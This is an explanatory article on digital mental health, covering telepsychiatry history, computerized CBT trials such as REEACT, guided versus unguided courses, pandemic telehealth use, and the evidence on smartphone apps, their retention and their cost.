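# From telehealth and apps to generative AI chatbots in digital mental health

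## What is digital mental health, and how is a tool judged to work?

Digital mental health is the use of communications technology and software to assess, support or treat people with mental health problems. It includes video appointments with a psychiatrist, web courses on managing panic, phone apps for recording moods and conversations with chatbots. *Digital transformation of mental health services* notes that some people associate the term with apps and virtual reality, while others think of artificial intelligence or digital phenotyping, which infers things like sleep from a phone's sensors.

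### The main kinds of tool

Five kinds of tool make up most of the field. Several deliver cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment that addresses thoughts and behavior.

| Kind of tool | Who or what does the talking | Is a clinician present? | Is the content fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telehealth | A human clinician, by video, telephone or message | Yes, at a distance | No |
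| Internet-based CBT | Web lessons and exercises, sometimes with messages from a human guide | At intervals in guided courses; otherwise no | Yes, apart from the guide's messages |
| Mental health app | Lessons, exercises or mood tracking on a smartphone | Usually not | Yes |
| Scripted chatbot | Software that picks from replies people wrote in advance | Usually not | Yes, though the order varies |
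| Generative chatbot | A large language model that composes each reply | Usually not | No |

Telehealth changes where care takes place but leaves the rest much the same. Internet-based CBT also removes the appointment. In a 2025 editorial in World Psychiatry, Gerhard Andersson, a Swedish psychologist with a long record of trials in this area, describes it as treatment in a course format that needs no scheduled real-time sessions. A clinician may still support the patient through the course, and guided courses often work better than self-guided ones.

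Chatbots can be further divided into scripted and generative ones. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* (Ni and Jia, 2025), which mapped 36 studies of AI tools, separates chatbots that only follow rules from agents that also use a classifier to guess the intent or mood of the user's message before replying. Both are scripted in the sense that no large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate more) composes their replies. Generative chatbots use such a model. Some are built for mental health support, while others, such as ChatGPT, are general-purpose products that people also turn to when upset.

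Before generative chatbots, open-ended conversation required a person. Software could reach many people without a clinician only by giving them prewritten material, and a developer could check every sentence of it before release. A generative chatbot can hold an open-ended conversation with no clinician present, which makes it appealing but also causes much of the difficulty of testing it.

Legal and commercial labels are a separate way to classify these tools. A prescription digital therapeutic is treatment software that a regulator has cleared as a medical device and that a clinician prescribes. A wellness product is software for general well-being, with no claim to treat any disorder. In a review of the field in the same issue of World Psychiatry, Harvard Medical School psychiatrist John Torous and colleagues report that well over 99% of publicly available mental health apps are presented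 as well-being products rather than health devices.

### Why health services wanted software

Trained mental health workers are scarce. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026) estimated that 1.17 billion people, about one in seven, had a mental disorder in 2023, almost double the number in 1990. The age-adjusted rate rose by 24%, so population growth explains much of the increase. The total includes autism and intellectual disability, so it is larger than the number of people who might want therapy.

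In *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025), the World Health Organization (WHO) reported a median of 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. Governments spend a median of 2% of their health budgets on mental health, unchanged since 2017. At the global rate of mental illness, about 14,000 of every 100,000 people would have a disorder, or more than 1,000 for each worker. A therapist who holds 25 sessions a week and sees each patient 12 times can treat about 100 patients a year.

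Rich countries have shortages too. According to the US Health Resources and Services Administration's *Behavioral Health Workforce Brief 2025* (2025), 40% of Americans, or 137 million people, lived in an area with an official shortage of mental health professionals in December 2025. *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)*, a tabulation of the same designations by the health policy organization KFF, shows that these areas met 27% of their need at the end of 2025 and would have required 6,800 more practitioners to lose the label. That is about one extra practitioner for every 20,000 residents, which suggests that an area could lose the label and still leave many people without treatment. However, the figures may also overstate the shortage. Becker's Behavioral Health, a trade publication, points out that officials define many shortage areas by the ratio of psychiatrists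 to residents, which may miss psychologists, social workers and others who also give therapy.

### In what sense the field moved on

This arithmetic underlies Torous and colleagues' description in World Psychiatry of digital mental health as "transitioning beyond traditional telehealth" toward smartphone apps, virtual reality and generative AI. Video visits spread quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and psychiatry used them more than any other medical specialty. But a video visit still takes a clinician's time. By 2024 telehealth visits had fallen to less than half of their pandemic peak. Torous and colleagues attribute the decline partly to unstable legislation and partly to a deeper doubt that telehealth alone could do much for access or quality.

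Researchers and companies have shifted their attention to generative AI more than clinics have changed their practice. Few clinics are fully virtual, and most mix online with in-person care. Torous and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which 96% of chatbots across health care ran on decision trees. The review predates the rush that followed ChatGPT, but in 2025 they still called such chatbots common. Andersson argues in World Psychiatry that for many conditions, internet treatments such as online CBT now have stronger evidence than face-to-face therapy, at least in the size of studies and quality of data, yet clinical services seldom offer them routinely.

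Each new kind of tool joined the earlier ones, and the largest change may have come outside clinics. Torous and fellow editors of the journal *JMIR Mental Health* write in *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (2026) that more people may already use chatbots than therapists for mental health support. Inside clinics, Torous and colleagues favor hybrids, in which patients use software with help from a clinician or a "digital navigator" who coaches them on the technology.

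### How a trial measures benefit

Trials of tools for depression and anxiety commonly use two short questionnaires. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) asks nine questions about problems over the past two weeks, such as low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27, and clinicians usually read 10 or more as a sign of at least moderate depression. The GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) works the same way, with seven questions about worry and tension and a total of 0 to 21. Both take a few minutes and need no interviewer. Because people rate their own symptoms, however, scores can reflect their hopes for a treatment as well as any real recovery.

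A lower symptom score after a month with an app is, by itself, weak evidence that the app worked. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better a month later anyway. A randomized controlled trial accounts for this by randomly assigning people to the tool or a comparison group. The two groups should then start out alike, and any improvement that comes with time should occur in both, so the difference between their scores estimates the tool's effect.

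Suppose the average PHQ-9 score falls by 6 points in the group with the app and by 3 points in the comparison group. Suppose also that the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average, is 5. The standardized effect size is the gap divided by the spread:

(6 − 3) / 5 = 0.6

By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, an effect of 0.6 means the average person with the app ends up with milder symptoms than about 73% of the comparison group.

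Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers pool trials that used different questionnaires, but it also makes the result depend on who took part. A trial that admits only people with similar scores will have a smaller standard deviation. If it is 4, the same 3-point gap becomes 0.75, so the raw difference in points is also worth checking.

### Why the comparison group matters so much

In the example, the comparison group might have been on a waitlist, promised the app after the trial. An active control group gets some other real activity or care in the meantime. Suppose researchers repeat the trial with the same app and similar participants, but give the comparison group a mood diary and a friendly weekly message. That group's scores fall by 5 points. The app users' scores fall by 6 points, as before, so the effect size drops to (6 − 5) / 5 = 0.2.

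Of the 6 points of improvement with the app, 3 would have come with time alone. Another 2 came from things that the diary and the messages also provide, which are some structure, some attention and the belief that help has arrived. Only 1 point came from what is specific to the app. This assumes that the parts simply add up, which they may not. A waitlist can also make a tool look better than it is, because people who know that treatment is coming may put off other steps they would have taken.

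Real trials follow this pattern. Torous and colleagues report in World Psychiatry that, in a recent meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many trials), CBT in virtual reality beat waitlists and educational material for anxiety disorders but did not differ significantly from active treatments. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* cites a more direct test, which compared purpose-built digital programs with collections of popular material people find when searching online for help. Participants found the two about equally credible, expected about as much from each, and improved at nearly the same pace, with an effect size between the groups below 0.15. Some researchers call this a digital placebo effect.

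Both waitlist and active controls are useful. For someone with no prospect of care, the realistic alternative to an app may well be nothing, so a waitlist trial comes closer to that person's choice. A health service deciding which tool to pay for, or a scientist who wants to know whether the therapy content has any effect, needs an active control.

Active controls also make trials much harder to run, because smaller differences take more participants to detect. Under the usual statistical conventions, a trial needs about 45 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.6, and nearly 400 in each for an effect of 0.2. A finding of "no significant difference" from an active control can therefore mean that the tool adds nothing or that the trial was too small to tell. The trial of PEAR-004, a schizophrenia app that did no better than a sham app, had 112 patients, roughly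 enough to detect a medium effect but far too few for a small one.

*Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* cites pooled effect sizes of about 0.26 to 0.28 for apps, from 176 trials in depression and anxiety, and 0.28 to 0.31 for AI chatbots, from 39 trials. If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is 5 points, an effect size of 0.28 is a difference of 1.4 points.

### Dropout, and what scores leave out

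Many people stop using digital tools. As many as half of the people who consent to take part in a study of a mental health app never download it, and few of the rest use it for more than a few days, according to a passage from the World Psychiatry review that psychiatrist David Gratzer quotes in his weekly research digest, *Reading of the Week*.

Dropout changes the measured effect. Suppose 100 people receive the app from the earlier example, and 50 of them finish the program with an average fall of 6 points. The other 50 quit in the first week and improve by 3 points, as people on the waitlist did. Analyzing only the finishers gives an effect of 0.6. Analyzing everyone who was offered the app gives an average fall of 4.5 points and an effect of 0.3. Researchers call the second method intention-to-treat, and it is the fairer guide to what happens when a health service hands out a tool. It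 needs final scores from the people who quit, and researchers must estimate any missing scores with a statistical model. In World Psychiatry, Andersson advises setting a firm date for the final assessment, by telephone if need be, whether or not the patient has completed the treatment.

Trial results may not apply to people who never enter a trial. Andersson points out that admission rules screen out unsuitable patients, and that people with more difficult problems are less likely to seek treatment or accept an offer of it.

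A fall in the average score can also hide the people who got worse. Torous and colleagues write that digital health studies often report adverse events poorly, and that recent trials in people with severe mental illness have found negative effects in as many as 20% of participants. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* notes that the field still lacks an agreed framework for identifying and reporting such events, like the one drug trials have.

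Much of the research on generative chatbots is at too early a stage for these problems to arise. The same editorial cites a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT in mental health. In 83% of them, researchers typed prompts into the model and judged its answers, with no human participants. Only three were controlled trials.

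## How did therapy move onto video calls and web courses?

Psychiatry suits remote care better than most of medicine because a psychiatrist mainly needs to see and hear the patient. Doctors began testing remote psychiatry in the 1950s with closed-circuit television.

### Television clinics

By about 1959, staff at the Nebraska Psychiatric Institute in Omaha had linked their building to the university's anatomy department across the street, using two cameras, two microphones and two television sets. *When Television Was a Medical Device* (Humanities, 2017) describes a neurologist examining a patient over this link and a psychiatrist leading group therapy. The institute then won a federal grant for a longer connection, and in 1964 a microwave link joined it to the state mental hospital at Norfolk, 112 miles away. Some histories, including Von Hafften's *The History of Telepsychiatry*, date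 the Norfolk service to 1959. But Reba Benschoter, who directed the grant, remembered the exact day as December 2, 1964, according to the university's medical center, UNMC.

Norfolk had three staff psychiatrists for 27 wards. Psychiatrists in Omaha led regular therapy rounds on each ward over the link, and relatives could visit patients from a viewing station in the city. The number of inpatients fell from more than 900 in 1965 to 476 at the end of 1968. The Nebraska team attributed the drop to the extra psychiatric attention, along with new drugs and therapies. But they had no comparison hospital, and mental hospitals across the United States were discharging patients in those years, so it is unclear how much television contributed.

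Other hospitals set up similar links. In 1967 Dartmouth Medical School received a federal grant of $287,878 for a 24-hour service in New Hampshire. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Closed Circuit Psychiatry* (1967), a family doctor would phone to arrange an interview, then bring the patient to a studio at the local hospital to talk with a psychiatrist in another town. From 1969, psychiatrists at Massachusetts General Hospital used a video link to see patients at a clinic in Boston's Logan Airport.

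None of these television projects automated any part of the treatment, although ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist, appeared in 1966. A remote consultation could take more staff time than an ordinary one. *Telepsychiatry*, a guide for clinicians, describes how patients still came to a clinic, where a member of staff usually stayed with them during the session. By 1974 the United States had 11 active demonstration projects in television medicine. The equipment worked, but all the federally funded projects had closed by the early 1980s as the money ran out.

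Telepsychiatry spread again in the 1990s, notably in Australia. In the United States, payment rules held it back. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, historically paid for telehealth only when the patient was at a clinical site in a rural area, with limited exceptions, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended for Several More Years*. Medicare therefore did not cover most video appointments with a psychiatrist from home.

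### Therapy as a course

While video care grew slowly, other researchers tried to put the treatment itself into software. CBT was the obvious choice because much of it is teaching. A therapist explains how thoughts affect mood, asks the patient to write down a distressing thought and weigh the evidence for it, and assigns exercises to do before the next session. A program can present the same explanations and exercises to any number of people.

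Beating the Blues and MoodGYM became the best-known programs in Britain. Beating the Blues, a commercial product, had a 15-minute introductory video and eight sessions of about 50 minutes each, with homework in between. MoodGYM, which the Australian National University offered free, had five weekly modules and a sixth week of revision. Neither gave patients contact with a clinician or individual feedback on their work. The software took over the explanations and exercises, while a general practitioner (GP) still diagnosed the patient, prescribed any drugs and watched for danger.

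British health officials had reason to be interested in computerized CBT because therapists could not meet the demand for CBT. An official appraisal in 2006 gave cautious support to one commercial package for depression and asked for an independent evaluation. In 2009, national guidelines recommended computerized CBT as a first, low-intensity step for depression, with more intensive care for patients who needed it. Much of the evidence came from trials led by the programs' developers. In 2011, *Meta-review of the effectiveness of computerised CBT in treating depression* still found only limited evidence that either program worked, and no basis for preferring one.

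### The REEACT trial

The independent evaluation was a trial called REEACT, which Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) reported in *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care*. Between 2009 and 2011 they recruited 691 adults from 83 general practices in England. All participants scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, with an average of almost 17. The researchers randomly assigned them to usual GP care, either alone or with one of the two programs. Technicians telephoned the patients in the program groups each week to encourage them and solve computer problems.

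| | Beating the Blues | MoodGYM | Usual care only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 210 | 242 | 239 |
| Logged in at least once | 83% | 77% | – |
| Median sessions completed | 2 of 8 | 1 of 6 | – |
| Finished the course, among those who started | 18% | 16% | – |
| PHQ-9 still 10 or more at four months | 50% | 49% | 44% |

The programs had no measurable benefit over usual care at four months, the trial's main endpoint. MoodGYM patients did better at 12 months, when 30% of them still scored 10 or more, compared with 40% of the usual-care group, but by 24 months the difference was no longer statistically significant. Beating the Blues, a paid program, did no better than the free MoodGYM at any point.

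Usual care was a demanding comparison because roughly four in five patients in every group took medication for depression, and 19% of the usual-care group said they had used computerized CBT anyway. Gilbody and colleagues planned the trial to detect a rise in the recovery rate from 60% to 75%, so it could have missed a smaller difference. About a quarter of the participants had dropped out by four months.

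Gilbody and colleagues blamed the result mainly on low use of the programs rather than any weakness in the therapy itself. The trial cannot fully separate the two, since some people may have stopped because the sessions were not helping. The distinction matters less to a health service deciding whether to offer the programs, because offering them did not improve recovery in ordinary practice.

### What a human guide adds

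REEACT's technicians did not discuss the therapy with patients. Many other trials tested what researchers call guided courses, in which someone did. Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021) compared guided and unguided courses in *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*. They defined guidance as support with the therapeutic content, live or by message, from a professional or a trained layperson. Courses with only automated or technical help counted as unguided, so by that definition REEACT's courses were unguided.

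Only five of the trials they found compared guided and unguided courses directly, so they used a network meta-analysis, which adds indirect comparisons. For example, if guided courses beat a waitlist by 3.3 points and unguided courses beat one by 2.5, the implied gap between them is 0.8, even if no trial compared the two. The researchers also obtained individual patient records from 39 trials, including REEACT, and analyzed 8,107 people. The table shows how much lower PHQ-9 scores were than in each comparison group at the end of treatment.

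| | Against a waitlist | Against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Guided course | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Unguided course | 2.5 points | 0.9 points |

Guidance improved scores by an average of 0.8 points on a 27-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.4). This is a small effect, half as large as the difference between using a waitlist and using usual care as the comparison. The benefit looks larger when measured by the share of patients whose symptoms fell by at least half, which was 48% with a guide and 37% without.

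The benefit of a guide grew with the severity of the depression. People with mild symptoms, a PHQ-9 score of 5 to 9, did about as well without one. Among people who started with moderately severe symptoms, 55% of those with a guide halved their scores, against 40% of those without. Karyotaki and colleagues suggested giving unguided courses to people with mild symptoms and guided courses to everyone else. Even for the more severely ill, though, guidance may mainly speed up recovery. Guided and unguided courses did not differ significantly in the eight trials that followed patients for six months, or in the eight that followed them for a year.

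The pooled finding that unguided courses beat usual care seems to conflict with REEACT. Part of the explanation is that REEACT's estimate for MoodGYM at four months ranged from about 1.1 points better than usual care to 1.2 points worse, which is consistent with a true benefit of 0.9. The range for Beating the Blues, from about 0.5 points better to 1.9 worse, excludes a benefit that large. The participants also differed. Most of the pooled trials recruited from the community, where volunteers tend to be people already looking for help online. REEACT recruited patients through their GPs, some of them by letter, and they may have been less interested in a web course.

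Guided courses seem to work about as well as in-person therapy. *Psychological Treatment of Depression in Primary Care* cites a network meta-analysis of 155 studies of CBT for depression, which found no significant differences between individual, group, telephone and guided self-help formats. Self-guided courses have more modest results. According to *Current state of scientific evidence on Internet-based interventions*, an earlier analysis by Karyotaki's group pooled 13 trials and found a standardized effect size of 0.27. Later trials of smartphone apps found almost the same effect.

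### Why guidance helps

The clearest effect of a guide is that people complete more of the course. In Karyotaki and colleagues' data, patients completed an average of 76% of the sessions in guided courses and 54% in unguided ones. The gap was wider in an older review of depression courses, quoted in *Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression*, which gave these completion rates: 72% with a therapist, 65% with administrative staff who only helped people through the program, and 26% with no support.

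The small difference between therapists and administrative staff suggests that much of what a guide contributes is not expertise. Karyotaki and colleagues also found no strong evidence that it mattered whether the guide was a trained layperson, a psychology student or a licensed therapist. A patient who knows that someone will look at the week's exercises has a reason to do them. A guide can also notice that a patient has misunderstood an exercise and explain it in another way, which a fixed course cannot do. Working alone through an hour of lessons takes concentration and motivation, both of which depression reduces. This may be why the more severely depressed gain the most from guidance.

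However, finishing more of a course does not always mean getting better. *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services* describes a trial for generalized anxiety in which telephone or email guidance raised completion but not recovery. Another trial, of a depression course, found no significant difference between patients with and without a therapist's guidance. A later trial by Gilbody and colleagues found that guided patients had an advantage at four months, but it had disappeared by 12 months.

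Some kinds of human contact are also not enough. REEACT's staff tried to reach each patient a median of 13 times, and patients answered about three calls on average. The calls covered motivation and technical problems, but most patients still stopped after a session or two.

### The pandemic and what remained

When COVID-19 closed clinics in 2020, the US government relaxed its rules on telehealth, and therapy moved online within weeks. *Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) measured the change using the claims of 9.5 million people in traditional Medicare. The telehealth share of outpatient mental health claims rose from 2.1% before the pandemic to 54.4% between March and December 2020, then averaged 42.9% from 2021 to 2023.

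Mental health care returned to in-person visits more slowly than other branches of medicine. Telehealth accounted for 40% of outpatient mental health and substance use visits in the spring and summer of 2020 and 36% a year later, while its share of other outpatient visits fell from 11% to 5%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Higher mental telehealth use sustained more than a year into pandemic*. In a national survey of adults covering 2021 to 2023, more than 45% of visits for mental health conditions took place by telehealth, compared with 3.3% of other visits, according to HealthDay's *Use of Telehealth Much Greater for Mental Health Versus Non-Mental Health Conditions* (2026).

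Mental health has since become the main use of telehealth. Among commercially insured Americans, 67% of telehealth visits in 2024 were for behavioral health, which covers mental health and substance use, according to the American Hospital Association's *Behavioral Health Outpaces Primary Care in 2024* (2025). FAIR Health, a nonprofit that keeps a database of private insurance claims, found that 52.1% of telehealth patients had a claim for a mental health condition in the first quarter of 2026, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *US telehealth utilization climbs 10.1% in Q1, led by mental health visits*.

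The American rules that allow this are still temporary. Medicare's pandemic waivers expired on January 30, 2026, and Congress later restored them retroactively, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*. Until December 31, 2027, Medicare patients may receive telehealth at home, in any part of the country, and by telephone without video. The extension also postpones a requirement that patients have an in-person visit within the six months before receiving mental health care by telehealth, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Telepsychiatry and Hybrid Practice FAQs*.

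### Is therapy at a distance as good?

Trials mostly show no difference between therapy in person and therapy by telephone or video. *Telehealth v. face-to-face provision of care to patients with depression* (Scott, Clark and colleagues, 2022) reviewed nine randomized trials with 1,268 patients. In each trial, one group had therapy in person and the other had the same or very similar therapy, mostly CBT, by telephone or video. At the end of treatment, the pooled standardized effect size was 0.04 in favor of telehealth. The confidence interval ran from 0.21 in favor of telehealth to 0.13 in favor of meeting in person, which is compatible with only a small advantage either way. Patients were about equally satisfied, and in the one trial that measured it, the working bond between therapist and patient was as strong at a distance.

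This evidence has gaps. All nine trials took place in the United States, only six supplied data for the pooled result on depression, and most followed patients for four months or less. More than half had a high risk of bias because many participants dropped out. Scott and colleagues also left out psychiatric care from hospital specialists.

Broader reviews reach similar conclusions. *Telehealth Versus Face-to-face Psychotherapy for Less Common Mental Health Conditions* covers 12 trials, including ones on bulimia, substance use and cancer-related distress, and reports no significant difference in symptoms at any time point. According to *Symptom Trajectories and Attendance in Face-to-Face and Online Psychiatric Follow-Up*, a meta-analysis by Hagi and colleagues also found no significant difference across 26 trials of telepsychiatry with 2,290 patients. The meta-analysis did find an advantage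 for telepsychiatry in depression, but that estimate came from six trials and was barely statistically significant.

People who join such a trial are willing to accept either format, so the results apply less well to patients who dislike video or have no private room at home.

### The same number of hours

Telehealth widened access for people who live far from a clinic or cannot easily leave home, although licensing rules still limit which states a clinician's patients can be in. Rural residents relied on it more than others for mental health and substance use care. But it did not give therapists more hours to treat patients.

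McBain and colleagues counted an average of 9,033 Medicare mental health claims a month per 100,000 people before the pandemic and 9,395 from 2021 to 2023, a rise of 4%. They concluded that video visits had largely replaced in-person visits. Monthly spending rose more, from about $71,100 to $87,800 per 10,000 people after adjusting for inflation.

Behavioral health visits by commercially insured patients increased by 44% between 2018 and 2024, according to the American Hospital Association. Telehealth may have helped by making appointments easier to keep, but demand also rose in those years, and the figures do not separate the two effects. Each extra visit still needed a clinician, and the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Virtual Solutions for Depression and Anxiety* (2025) noted that even well-insured Americans in areas with plenty of providers could wait weeks or months for a first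 therapy appointment.

Guided web courses let therapists treat more people in the same number of hours. If a guide spends 15 minutes a week on each patient for nine weeks, the average course length in Karyotaki and colleagues' analysis, each patient takes 2.25 hours instead of about 12 for ordinary weekly therapy. A therapist who could treat 100 people a year in sessions could therefore guide more than 500. Even that increase falls far short of the worldwide need. Guides can also be hard to find when people most need them, as Oehler, Scholze and colleagues (2021) noted in *Intervention Use and Symptom Change With Unguided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, which compared guided patients with people who used the same depression program without a guide during the pandemic.

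An unguided course has no such limit, since one more user costs almost nothing, but people tend to stop using it. Developers who wanted to reach millions therefore needed software that could keep people engaged without human support, and many of them turned to the smartphone.

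## What did smartphone apps achieve, and where did they fall short?

People carry their phones almost everywhere, so an app can offer a breathing exercise on a bus or prompt them to record their mood every evening. Otherwise, most mental health apps contain much the same material as a web course, split into pieces that take a few minutes each.

### Lessons, exercises and mood ratings

In *Identifying what works in mental health apps*, Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026) checked the apps in 169 randomized trials for 34 therapeutic techniques. The average app combined about seven. Two-thirds of the apps taught users about their condition, for example how avoiding a feared situation maintains the fear. More than half offered relaxation exercises, a similar share offered mindfulness, and about 45% asked users to track something such as their mood.

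On a typical day, a user might rate their mood, listen to a five-minute lesson and write down a worrying thought along with the evidence against it. If they forget the next day, the app sends a reminder. Some apps use the ratings to suggest a lesson.

Many of the apps people download are simpler. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) examined 93 popular Android apps. Mindfulness or meditation was the main technique in 26 of them, mood or symptom tracking in 22, and breathing exercises in seven.

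The market grew quickly. Baumel and colleagues cite a 2015 WHO survey that counted about 15,000 health apps, at least 29% of them (more than 4,000) for mental health. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of 10,000 to 20,000 mental health apps. Most have few users. In their first search of the Google Play store, Baumel's team found 323 relevant apps with at least 5,000 installs each, and eight of those apps accounted for more than half of the roughly 92 million installs.

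### Small average effects

*Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps*, by Linardon, Torous and colleagues (2024), the largest analysis of app trials, covered 176 trials and found pooled effect sizes of 0.28 for depression and 0.26 for generalized anxiety. The researchers estimated that for every 12 or so people offered an app, one more would improve than in the comparison group. The effects persisted at later follow-ups and when the researchers excluded small trials and those with a higher risk of bias.

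Results for other conditions varied widely and often came from only a few trials. The effect was 0.52 for social anxiety (10 trials), 0.51 for obsessive-compulsive symptoms (five trials) and only 0.12 for post-traumatic stress (17 trials). Two trials on fear of heights found a large effect of 0.90, while two on panic found a slightly negative effect that could easily be due to chance.

As in other trials of digital tools, apps did better against inactive controls than against placebo or usual care, according to *Apps for depression and anxiety*, The Mental Elf's commentary on the 2024 analysis. Inactive controls are common; in the trials Kraiss and colleagues collected, 80 of the 167 comparison groups were on a waitlist or received nothing.

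Only 6% of the 176 trials met all five criteria for a low risk of bias, and 39% met two or fewer. About 80% of the trials in Kraiss and colleagues' collection recruited people without a mental health problem or with symptoms too mild for a diagnosis, so they provide less evidence about patients in a clinic.

Researchers have been cautious about the evidence as a whole. In *Mobile phone-based interventions for mental health*, Goldberg, Lam and colleagues (2022) reviewed 14 meta-analyses covering 145 trials and 47,940 participants. They rated no effect "convincing", a grade that requires large samples and consistent results across trials. In 2019 Weisel, Fuhrmann and colleagues had concluded in *Standalone smartphone apps for mental health* that the evidence did not yet justify recommending apps as a treatment on their own. More than 100 new trials have since made the average benefit more certain,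 but it is still small.

Part of the reason may be which techniques developers included. Kraiss and colleagues found that apps with more techniques did slightly better, by about 0.03 standard deviations for each additional technique. Exposure techniques, in which people face what they fear step by step, had the strongest links with reduced anxiety. But only 18 of the 340 groups in the trials practiced exposure in real situations, while 104 practiced relaxation. These associations come from comparing trials, and apps with exposure may also differ from the others in other ways.

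Only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported adverse events, according to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024). In the 13 app groups with usable data, 6.7% of participants got worse, although some might have got worse without an app.

### From 100,000 installs to a full course

Baumel and colleagues measured how people use apps they download outside a trial. They drew on anonymous phone-use records from a commercial panel, covering August 2017 to July 2018, and had retention data for 59 of their 93 apps. The table applies the median app's figures to 100,000 people who install it and open it once.

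| Days after first opening the app | Share who open it that day | Out of 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% | 69,400 |
| 15 | 3.9% | 3,900 |
| 30 | 3.3% | 3,300 |

Trials in Kraiss and colleagues' collection measured results after about six weeks on average. The panel data stop at day 30, when people following a program of that length would still have almost two weeks to go. Baumel and colleagues cite one completion figure, from the public website of MoodGYM, the free web course in the REEACT trial. Fewer than 1% of the site's users finished every module. At that rate, fewer than 1,000 of the 100,000 would finish the course.

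If the 3,300 people who remained on day 30 benefited as much as people in trials, about 290 of them would improve who otherwise would not have. That estimate assumes that everyone who left gained nothing, which is too pessimistic. The median breathing app had no users left on day 30, but Baumel and colleagues point out that someone may learn a breathing exercise in a few days and no longer need the app.

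The retention figure also leaves out people who still use the app but did not open it that day. Someone who uses an app twice a week has only a two-in-seven chance of being counted. If all the remaining users were like that, there would be about 11,500 of them, fewer than one in eight of those who started.

Some apps keep people longer. Day-30 retention was 6.1% for mood and symptom trackers and 8.9% for peer-support apps, though only two of the apps relied mainly on peer support. PTSD Coach, an app for post-traumatic stress, was still in use by 41.6% of its users after a month and 19.4% after six months, according to its developers.

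People in trials also persist longer than the public. In Kraiss and colleagues' data, 28% of participants in the app groups had dropped out by the end of treatment. Trial staff enroll participants, remind them to complete questionnaires and often pay them for doing so, which encourages them to continue. Even participants who stay in a trial may not finish the program. *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2025) cites trials in which up to 60% of participants did not complete all the modules.

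The same researchers asked whether people who use an app more also improve more. In 13 trials with usable data, the correlation was 0.16, so differences in use accounted for less than 3% of the differences in improvement. The correlation fell to 0.11 when they added seven trials that had reported a non-significant result without numbers, and assumed no link in those trials. Part of this weak link may exist because people who feel better are more willing to keep using the app. These figures do not support the Peterson Health Technology Institute's description of the link between use and results as strong.

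Retention may still matter despite the weak correlation among trial participants. Most of them used their app at least a little, so the trials provide little evidence about the much larger group who open an app once or twice and never return.

### Apps in a large health system

A clinician's recommendation might give patients more reason to keep using an app than finding it in an app store would. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, an insurer and care provider with about 4.6 million members, offered members six apps and online programs for free, including Calm, Headspace and SilverCloud. Clinicians could send a patient a link by secure message.

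*Clinical Use of Mental Health Digital Therapeutics* (Ridout, Ridout and colleagues, 2024) found that 335,250 adults had a mental health appointment at Kaiser between May 2020 and December 2021. Clinicians recommended an app to 53,546 of them, or 16%, within a month of the first visit. The study did not measure how many patients opened one. It supports only part of the description in *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* (Torous and Cipriani, 2025), which cites it as one of the largest clinical rollouts of mental health apps, reaching over a third of a million patients with low clinician adoption and low patient engagement.

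Most of the recommendations came from therapists, who suggested an app to about 25% of their patients, compared with 3% for physicians. Patients who got a recommendation were younger and had fewer other illnesses than those who did not. They were also less likely to have been diagnosed with depression, bipolar disorder or psychosis than similar patients who got no recommendation. The records don't include advice that clinicians gave only in person, so the true share of patients who were recommended an app may be higher than 16%.

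Ridout and colleagues also surveyed Kaiser's mental health staff. Among those who recommended apps, 84% usually did so by message and only 12% during an appointment, and 38% recommended a particular module rather than the app as a whole. About 64% later asked patients whether the app had helped, a rate that Ridout and colleagues say would look very low for a drug or medical device. Ordinary practice may involve even less follow-up, because only 8% of staff answered the survey and they were probably more interested in apps than their colleagues.

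*Integrating digital therapeutics for patients with mental illness into clinical practice* (Kitay, Mohr and Schueller, 2026) still describes clinical adoption in the United States as low.

### Who pays, and for how many people

Employers and insurers buy many of these tools for their workers and members. In 2025, the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, reviewed 15 commercial products for depression and anxiety, using 130 articles. It sorted them into three categories: self-guided tools, which offer lessons and activities, sometimes with a coach; prescription digital therapeutics, which were DaylightRx for anxiety and Rejoyn for depression; and blended care, which adds therapists and psychiatrists to the digital content.

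| | Self-guided tools | Prescription digital therapeutics | Blended care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | PHQ-9 fell 6.9 points, 3.9 more than in comparison groups | Better than usual care alone | PHQ-9 fell 7.7 points, mostly in studies with no comparison group |
| Assumed price | $2 a month per member | $280 per course of treatment | $6 a month per member, plus about $792 a year in therapy per active user |
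| Yearly spending per million commercially insured members | $3.6 million lower | $8.7 million lower | $25.2 million higher |

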